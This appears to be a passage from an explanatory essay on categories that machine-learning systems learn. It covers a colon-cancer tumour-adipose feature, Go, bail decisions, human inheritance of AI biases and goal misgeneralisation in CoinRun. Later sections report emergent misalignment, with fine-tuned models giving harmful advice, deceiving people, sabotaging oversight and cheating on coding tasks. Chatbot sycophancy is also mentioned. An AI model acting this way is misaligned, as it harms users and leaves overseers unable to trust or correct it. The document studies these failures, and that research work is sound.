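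To find out what else the network was using, the team used a second network, which measures how similar images look, to sort small patches of tissue into 200 clusters. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's slides explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variation. One cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest. It showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells close to fat, and the team named it the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this feature alone predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 and 0.68 in two sets of new patients, not far below the full network's 0.70 and 0.69.

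People found the feature easy to recognise. Five people judged whether each of 200 patches showed it, and, as in the chess study, an answer counted as right if it agreed with the machine's clusters. The two pathologists were right 87.0 and 90.5 per cent of the time, and the three non-pathologists scored between 90.0 and 95.5 per cent. Recognising the feature evidently takes little medical training.

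In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists first studied examples of the feature. They then used an ordinary microscope to examine glass slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

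After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Death rates were not visibly different in patients who had the feature in one place (ratio 0.91) or several places (1.00). The results for deaths from the cancer itself were less clear, because there were only 36. The main planned comparison, which combined "several places" and "widespread", gave a ratio of 1.86, but the interval (0.95 to 3.62) included 1, which would mean no effect. The widespread feature on its own gave a ratio of 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70).

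This is the clearest case of people applying such a feature, because their scores can be checked against survival, which doesn't depend on the network's output. Its main weakness is that only two people learned the feature. Both were pathologists who co-wrote the study, and they practised together before they began scoring. They initially agreed on 72 per cent of the four-way grades and 90 per cent of the time on whether the feature was widespread, then settled their disagreements together. No one has yet shown that pathologists elsewhere could learn the feature from the same examples and score it as consistently.

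### Did people need the machine to find it?

The tumour-adipose feature had no name before 2021, but people could see it. That year, pathologists working without a model introduced a similar marker in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*. Their definition is narrower because the tumour cells must touch the fat, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the machine's category with the human one. Of 175 patches that Wulczyn's team had published as examples of the machine's feature, 66.9 per cent also met the human definition, including the 25 most typical. None of 125 patches without the machine's feature met it. Nearly all patches that fit the human definition therefore appear to have the machine's feature too.

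Reitsam and colleagues then looked at 138 tumours with no direct contact between cancer cells and fat. About a third still had the machine's feature, but patients with these tumours did not fare significantly worse than the others. The human definition may therefore capture the part of the machine's category that is linked to worse outcomes. But with only about 45 such tumours, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

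The narrower definition also suggests why the pattern predicts survival. Tumour cells that touch fat may be able to feed on it, and Reitsam and colleagues found that high activity in two genes involved in handling fatty acids seemed to go with a poor prognosis. Later work supports the link between the pattern and survival. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients, reports that direct contact with fat is more common in tumours that networks rate as high-risk. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, links such contact to worse outcomes, though every study it includes was retrospective. None of this establishes that the fat makes the cancer more dangerous. Still, pathologists can apply the distinction and have a plausible hypothesis about why it works, so they understand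 it better than anyone understands AlphaZero's concepts.

### Do Go players copy the programs or learn from them?

Go players have had years to learn from machines. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, who said afterwards that it made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Similar programs became publicly available in 2017. They are now everywhere in serious study of the game, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

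In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move using KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. A move's score is 100 minus the gap between the chance of winning after KataGo's choice and the chance after the player's. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance and the player's gives 52 per cent, the score is 97. The average score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

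Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence not previously on record. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which left novel moves about 0.09 points behind. Since novel moves were still no better than other moves on average, the title's claim that AI improved decisions "by increasing novelty" is doubtful. Shin and colleagues themselves leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

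The players might simply have memorised what the programs do. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggest that people may be copying machine solutions and passing them on. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
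- They looked at later moves, since 99 per cent of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 machine moves to the historical record, as if the programs had played them before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

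These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised long sequences, but they don't rule out copying on a smaller scale. A player might reuse a machine's pattern in one corner even when the position on the whole board is new, or remember a program's second-best move. KataGo is the same general kind of program as those the players studied, so part of the rise in scores could come from players adopting a style the programs share. But KataGo plays so much better than any person that moves closer to its standard are very probably better.

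The timing alone cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes another study in which Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes a general change in professional Go a less likely explanation.

Go therefore provides stronger evidence than the chess experiment that people can apply what they learn from machines to new positions, but less evidence about what they learned. Shin and colleagues did not isolate a concept in a program and trace it into human play, and players may make better moves without understanding why those moves work.

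### Whale calls and the faces of defendants

A network can also suggest a distinction that people then have to identify and test. Sperm whales exchange patterned calls known as codas, whose meaning is largely unknown. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (Beguš and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to imitate recordings of codas. Like the face generator in the smile-detector study, it produces its output from a list of numbers. The researchers set one number to an extreme value and estimate how properties of the resulting sounds change. If a property responds consistently, the network has probably learned to control it, and whales may use it to carry meaning.

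The team checked the method on human language, where researchers already know which differences matter, but no such check is available for whales. A convincing imitation of a person's speech has to reproduce features of the voice that don't affect the meaning of the words, and a network that imitates whales may likewise control properties that whales ignore. Biologists can use the method to learn what to listen for, but it doesn't by itself show that whales use or understand those properties. That evidence would have to come from the whales, for example from how they respond to calls that differ in only one property.

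*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used a similar approach to study how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A network given only a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Predictable variation is the part that all the available information together can predict, so if that were 20 per cent of the total, the mug shot would account for at most 10 per cent.

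To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers generated faces for which it predicted different chances that a judge would jail the person, and asked people to describe how the faces differed. Over 30 per cent of participants mentioned being well groomed, according to a report from Bocconi University. The procedure also revealed a second feature, "heavy-faced". Both features were associated with judges' real decisions even after the researchers controlled for demographics and for facial traits that psychologists had already studied. Ludwig and Mullainathan add in the working-paper version that even experts did not already know of these features.

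The participants put the machine's distinction into words, which the chess experiment did not ask the grandmasters to do. People can use those words to sort new photographs, so this is a case of application, although "well groomed" may capture only part of what the network detects. It is still unclear why grooming predicts the decisions. Judges may respond to it directly, or well-groomed defendants may differ in other ways that a judge notices in court. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing only the defendant's grooming.

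If judges do respond to grooming, the network has found a shortcut in human judgement. It learned which defendants judges jail, and those may not be the ones they ought to jail. Learning the machine's distinction would therefore give judges a reason to stop responding to grooming, whereas in chess or pathology it gives people a reason to use the distinction.

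## Can machine categories distort how people see and judge?

The pathologists who learned to spot tumour cells close to fat got a useful distinction from a network. People can pick up mistaken distinctions from a network too, and in several experiments they did so within minutes. It is harder to find out whether such mistakes last, whether they spread through a population, and what happens when a machine sorts people.

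### Faces that look sadder

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a small bias from people to a network and then to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a convolutional network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as "more sad".

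The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the faces barely help predict a person's answer, the best guess is whichever answer is more common. Suppose the answers were random, with 53 per cent of them "sad". A network that always answered "sad" would match 53 per cent of them, while one that answered "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time would match about 50.2 per cent (0.53² + 0.47²). When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers like these, it called every set of faces sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same small bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points.

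Fifty new participants then worked with the network trained on human answers. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. Before they worked with the network, 49.9 per cent of their answers were "more sad". Among the first answers they gave on each trial, before seeing the network's answer for that set, the share averaged 56.3 per cent while they worked with it and reached 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks of trials.

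The researchers also ran the chain with people in place of the network. A second group saw the first group's answers and then judged new sets, calling 54.8 per cent of them sad. A third group worked with the second group's answers and hardly changed (50.6 per cent before, 51.5 per cent during). The second group had much less bias to pass on than the network did, so this result doesn't show that people resist each other's biases. In two extra conditions, the researchers mislabelled the source of the answers. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person called 55.3 per cent of sets sad in the last block, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI called 54.6 per cent sad. People therefore seem to have learned more from the network partly because its answers were more one-sided and partly because they knew it was a machine.

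The experiment stopped after one turn of the loop, since nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers. That turn roughly doubled the bias, from 3.1 points above half to 6.3. If every turn doubled the bias, the judgements would soon be worthless. But participants working alone lost most of their lean towards "sad" after the first block, so people also correct themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger over more turns. It also doesn't show whether the faces came to look sadder, since participants may just have answered "sad" more often when they were unsure.

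In a second task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. The researchers wrote the programs' answers instead of using a trained system. A program that overstated the share by 25 percentage points shifted people's estimates by about 2 points in a short session and 5 in a longer one, while an accurate program made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the one that overstated the share, but both had equally strong effects.

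### An error that outlasts the adviser

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a machine's error after the machine is switched off. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made of dark and light cells. Half of them learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite. A pretend AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells, which it always got wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the procedure but first told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows the percentage of judgements that were wrong for the mixture the AI always mislabelled.

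| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute 2023, experiment 2 | AI, then alone | 35 | 18 |
| | Alone throughout | 6 | 5 |
| Vicente and Matute 2023, experiment 3 | AI, then alone | 37 | 33 |
| | Alone, then AI | 7 | 37 |
| Vicente and Matute 2026, experiment 3 | AI, then alone | 35 | 24 |
| | Warning and AI, then alone | 32 | 15 |
| | Warning, alone throughout | 4 | 6 |

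After the AI was turned off, unwarned people who had worked with it still made its error about four times as often as people who had not. They also tended to extend the error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which suggests that some had moved the boundary of "positive" rather than only memorised answers. Practising alone first did not visibly protect people. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not either, since 81 per cent of participants in the third 2023 experiment reported detecting mistakes in its advice.

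Individual results varied widely around these averages. In that experiment, the average error rate was 33 per cent, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some participants probably adopted the AI's rule almost completely while others ignored it.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to go back to looking carefully, or that they may have learned a new rule. Learning a new rule could have been reasonable, because the disease was invented and participants knew nothing about it beyond a short set of instructions, so they could treat the AI's labels as further evidence of what "positive" meant. The effect might be weaker in a hospital, where a doctor can check a diagnosis against later tests and the patient's recovery, or stronger, because real diagnoses are much harder than counting colours.

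The 2023 paper claims that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but its second phase came immediately after the first. The whole task took about 13 minutes in the last 2026 experiment.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the second 2026 experiment, after the AI was switched off, warned participants made about half as many of its errors as unwarned ones. In the third, the warned group's error rate was 15 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24 per cent or from the 6 per cent rate among people who had never had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute interpret the lack of a significant difference between the warned group and the people who never had help as a sign that the warning worked, but with about 80 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

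*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an article from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, describes a case outside the laboratory. A clinician named Rickard began to anticipate the outputs of a model that assessed children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The model was still in a silent trial, in which its predictions don't inform anyone's care. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The hospital considers the change beneficial, but the same process could pass on a model's errors. The case is valuable because it covers years instead of minutes, but with one person and no comparison group, it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the model.

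### Who looks like a financial manager?

Machines may also change which members of a category people consider typical. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3 per cent of financial managers. Before and after seeing some of these images, participants looked at photographs of six people and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38.2 per cent of the time after. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead chose the white man 28.4 per cent of the time before and 27.3 per cent after.

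A shift of nearly 6 points is notable because participants saw each set of three images for only a second and a half. But they made their second round of choices immediately afterward, while the images were fresh in their minds. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports related experiments in which simulated AI advice strengthened gender stereotypes in several samples of English-speaking adults. Its title indicates that advice could also reverse a stereotype, so the direction of the influence depends on the advice.

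Chatbots may affect moral judgements in a similar way. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, while increasing their trust in the chatbot. A person who asks whether they were in the wrong, and always hears that they weren't, might become less likely to apply "in the wrong" to themselves. Dohnány and colleagues argue that over long conversations a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, but they did not test this theory in an experiment.

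### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people respond, though only slightly, to faint pixel patterns like those that networks use to recognise ships. Such patterns had seemed to be beyond human sight. The researchers took a photograph of one thing, such as an omelette, and made two altered versions, one to push networks towards "cat" and the other to push them towards a different class. Participants could look at both for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like one.

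When no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the networks' favoured version in 52 per cent of trials, as they would if they followed the pattern in 4 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest. A network not used to make the images chose that version in 85.3 per cent of trials. The effect on people grew with larger changes, and over all sizes combined, their preference was between 5 and 7 points above chance.

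When the researchers showed the same pair but asked about the other class, people's choices shifted towards the other picture, so they were not just choosing whichever looked more distorted. This design also avoids a weakness in earlier work. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can often work out which label a machine gave to a misleading image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* then found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. People had apparently been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran's participants could not do this so easily, because both pictures showed the same omelette.

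The result is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns, but weak evidence that such patterns distort everyday judgement. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the largest changes used in these comparisons. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone might alter photographs on a large scale, for example to make a politician seem more trustworthy. They did not test this, and making a politician seem more trustworthy may be harder than making a picture look more like a cat.

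### Groups that nobody knows they belong to

A machine that sorts people can harm them even if no person ever thinks in its categories. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, discusses this in "The Theory of Artificial Immutability" (2022). She uses the term "algorithmic group" for a set of people whom a system treats alike because of some correlation in its data, although society doesn't recognise them as a group. Some of these groups are easy to describe, such as dog owners or sad teenagers. Others are defined by a pattern of clicks or electronic signals, and are in effect machine-only concepts applied to people.

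Discrimination law generally protects people on listed grounds, such as race, sex, religion, disability and age. Owning a dog is not one of them, so a lender that turned down dog owners would not be discriminating directly on a protected ground.

Recruitment provides a more realistic case. Evolv, an American company, analysed data on job applicants and employees. In 2013 *The Economist* reported its finding that applicants who used a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and changed jobs less often than those who used the one that came with their computer. Suppose an employer's system learned this pattern and marked down everyone who used a pre-installed browser. The rejected applicants would have no common identity, would probably never learn why they had failed, and would not be named as a group in any statute.

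Existing law on indirect discrimination could still help some of them. In European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If 70 per cent of applicants over 55 use the pre-installed browser, compared with 40 per cent of younger ones, a rule that rejects its users lets through 30 per cent of the older applicants and 60 per cent of the younger. The employer would then have to justify the rule, which would be difficult if a short test of relevant skills worked as well.

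Discrimination law can help people who don't have the protected characteristic. In 2015 the European Union's Court of Justice considered a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. The court held that a shopkeeper there could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma.

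This reply to Wachter works only where an algorithmic group overlaps with a protected one. If browser choice were unrelated to age, sex or ethnicity, the applicants would have no claim of this kind, however arbitrary the rule. Even where the groups overlap, someone has to discover the overlap by comparing results across protected groups, which a single rejected applicant can't do.

Wachter's own solution starts from one of the traditional reasons for protecting a characteristic, that people cannot change it. She argues that in practice people can't change which algorithmic groups they are in either, because they can't see the groups or understand what puts them there, and because the groups keep shifting. She therefore wants the law to cover these groups. But every decision rule creates a group, including reasonable rules such as a lender's refusal of people who have repeatedly failed to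 repay loans. Her argument is more convincing as a reason to make organisations disclose and justify the cues they use than as a reason to protect every group that a system creates.

### Do people change to fit their category?

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike quarks, can react to being classified. In what he called the looping effect, people change in response to a classification, and experts then have to revise it. One of his examples is multiple personality. In "Making Up People" (2006), he recalls that patients typically had two or three personalities when the diagnosis revived around 1970, but within a decade the average was 17. Patients had learned from therapists and the media how people with the condition behaved, and experts' knowledge of the condition changed as a result.

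People who know how a system sorts them can respond to it. Someone might take out a credit card they don't need to improve their credit score, and the lender may later have to change its formula. This loop is shallow, because it changes the borrower's habits without changing their idea of what sort of person they are. Looping through self-understanding is hardly possible for Wachter's hidden groups, because their members don't know about them. Hacking allowed that institutions can also produce looping by the way they treat people. This might have happened in the hospital program that used cost as a stand-in for need. A patient with a low score would get no extra help, see doctors less often, cost less and score lower the next year. This is plausible, but the study of the program did not test for it.

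*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested whether people act differently when they believe a machine has predicted their choice. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41 per cent took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent of those who believed a random wheel had filled it.

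There was no real AI prediction, so the belief alone produced the effect. The effect is not specific to machines. In written scenarios about everyday decisions, such as a job interview, 26.7 per cent of people gave the corresponding answer when an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 36.6 per cent when a human expert had predicted it and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction.

In another version, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them it always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half that they would take only Box B. The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. The rise came mainly from participants for whom the AI always predicted "both", which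 meant that Box B was always empty. Anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to take both boxes next time. The study also does not test looping in Hacking's sense, because participants never learned what kind of person a machine had classified them as.

There is even less evidence about whole populations. Communications of the ACM reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in everyday conversation. But people said "sounds good" long before chatbots, and someone can adopt a phrase without categorizing anything differently. Professional Go is a better example. Play improved lastingly after 2016, which suggests that machines can change how a whole group of experts judges, although in that case the machines were mostly right.

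To find out whether a population can pick up a machine's error in the same way, researchers could follow hospitals that adopt the same diagnostic system at different times. Doctors would sort the same scans without assistance before the system arrived and again some years later. The set would include scans of a kind the system is known to misread. If the doctors had picked up its errors, their mistakes on those scans would rise first at the hospitals that adopted it first.

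## What happens when a system acts on a category nobody intended?

A doctor can overrule a diagnostic program that has learned the wrong category, but when a system acts by itself, people may not notice the mistake until the system has done something they didn't want. Some of the clearest demonstrations come from simple video games, where mistakes have minor consequences, such as missing a coin.

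### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to play it, with a reward of 10 for taking the coin and nothing for anything else. They used 100,000 different levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a reward for reaching the end would have been given for the same successes in every training level.

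The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but only because it played badly. Langosco and colleagues consider the skilful failure more dangerous because a capable agent can do more damage. Unlike the cost label in the hospital program, the reward recorded exactly what the designers wanted, so it was not at fault.

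*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because the coin is often in its path anyway. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from surviving longer, and Armstrong's team saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco's team, which scored the game differently, found that its agent reached the end without the coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin, so the coin may have had some influence.

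When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. By Armstrong's figures, an agent that always went right would miss the coin in fewer than half of those levels, and so lose the reward in only about 1 per cent of all training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

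Exceptions in training do not always work so well. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably contained cheese. One possible reason, based on Marty's formula for when a learner abandons a shortcut, is that a shortcut only slightly worse than the intended rule can take a lot of data to displace.

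In a third experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. That choice is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with either goal.

The two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different unintended categories. An "actor" chose moves, and a "critic" estimated how much reward each situation would bring. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The team made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was going right or going to the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was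 going to the wall, when its moves showed that it was going right.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an unintended change in a language model that is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case code with security holes. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Unlike in subliminal learning, the bad behaviour was visible in the training data, but only as code.

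*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment, the model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions, but in only 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often such answers occur, because the eight questions were selected. Betley's team also ran a control in which the user asked for the same vulnerable code for a security course. Training on these examples largely avoided the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the change, and the reason for writing it seems to matter.

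Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect extends beyond code. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money.

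The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for bad answers. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than a written example of bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training uses a representation the model already has.

Their more realistic tests gave milder results. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Training on answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model also became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

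### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to restore aligned behaviour almost at once, but most of that quick recovery came from a difference in response length.

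Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent therefore gives 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Comparison models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the rise. Ministral's score may partly reflect general damage, since it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability and gave fewer coherent answers.

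Betley's eight questions, the usual test, can miss a change in a model's behavior. After training on insecure code, the eight models' average rate of misaligned answers to these questions was zero to two decimal places, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18 on the scale above. Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues's team trained each combination only once, which is a weakness because Schreiber and Goldstein's results varied considerably between runs.

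### A broader category, or something else?

The training examples fit at least two categories: "insecure code, when someone asks for code" and "answers that harm the person asking". They did not determine which one the model would learn, just as the cloudy photographs could not distinguish tanks from weather. But a model that had simply learned the second category would give harmful answers nearly all the time, and GPT-4o gave them in only 6 per cent of samples on the larger set of questions. The competing explanations have to account for why harmful answers spread beyond code and why they appeared in only a small share of samples.

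One explanation is that bad examples are evidence about the kind of speaker who would write them, and the model shifts towards imitating that speaker, who behaves badly on other topics too. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such a shift, comparing its features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Some reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their working.

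Nadaf looked for a similar structure in a model not yet fine-tuned to misbehave. He ran the same text through a 14-billion-weight Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in the model's internal numbers reflected the description of the speaker. The differences in four fields overlapped by 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 expected by chance. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

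This is less decisive than it sounds, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which left no narrow behaviour to spread. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security-course control in judged answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the code was for teaching. The control is the best evidence that intent matters, so its failure in a second model is a problem for the persona explanation.

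Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from particular data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 settings. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the best layer. Both choices make the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that internal activity before fine-tuning predicts alignment scores afterwards.

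Li's team then compared fine-tuned models with models they had prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight evil answers. If fine-tuning merely switches on an evil persona, all three groups should follow a similar pattern. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
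| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |

Li and colleagues conclude that only fine-tuned models show a strong negative correlation. Three of the models support this, but in Olmo, telling the model to be evil produced a slightly stronger negative correlation than fine-tuning did. The prompted results also vary so much that their average means little.

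Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against a single evil persona. A version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the direction they had found after that training reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. The two kinds of harmful training had therefore not produced one common change that a single correction would remove.

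Emergent misalignment can reasonably be described as a model acting on "a broader category than intended", provided that the category is graded and depends on the training data. The category seems to influence answers most when the questions resemble the training examples. This is compatible with the model adopting a persona, since it might imitate a reckless speaker mainly when the prompt resembles those examples. The models also show little sign of having forgotten what harm is. A model that calls its own persona a "bad boy" still classifies the behaviour as bad, so training seems to have changed the category that guides its behaviour rather than what it can recognise.

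When an agent exceeds its authorised scope, the behaviour alone does not show that a mistaken concept caused it, because an agent can correctly classify a target as off limits and attack it anyway.

### Pointing at a diamond

A coin in CoinRun is a fixed set of pixels, but a more capable system that builds its own model of the world may describe things in terms its designers have never seen. The designers would then have to find what corresponds to "diamond" or "human welfare" in that model. This is the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model of the world contains.

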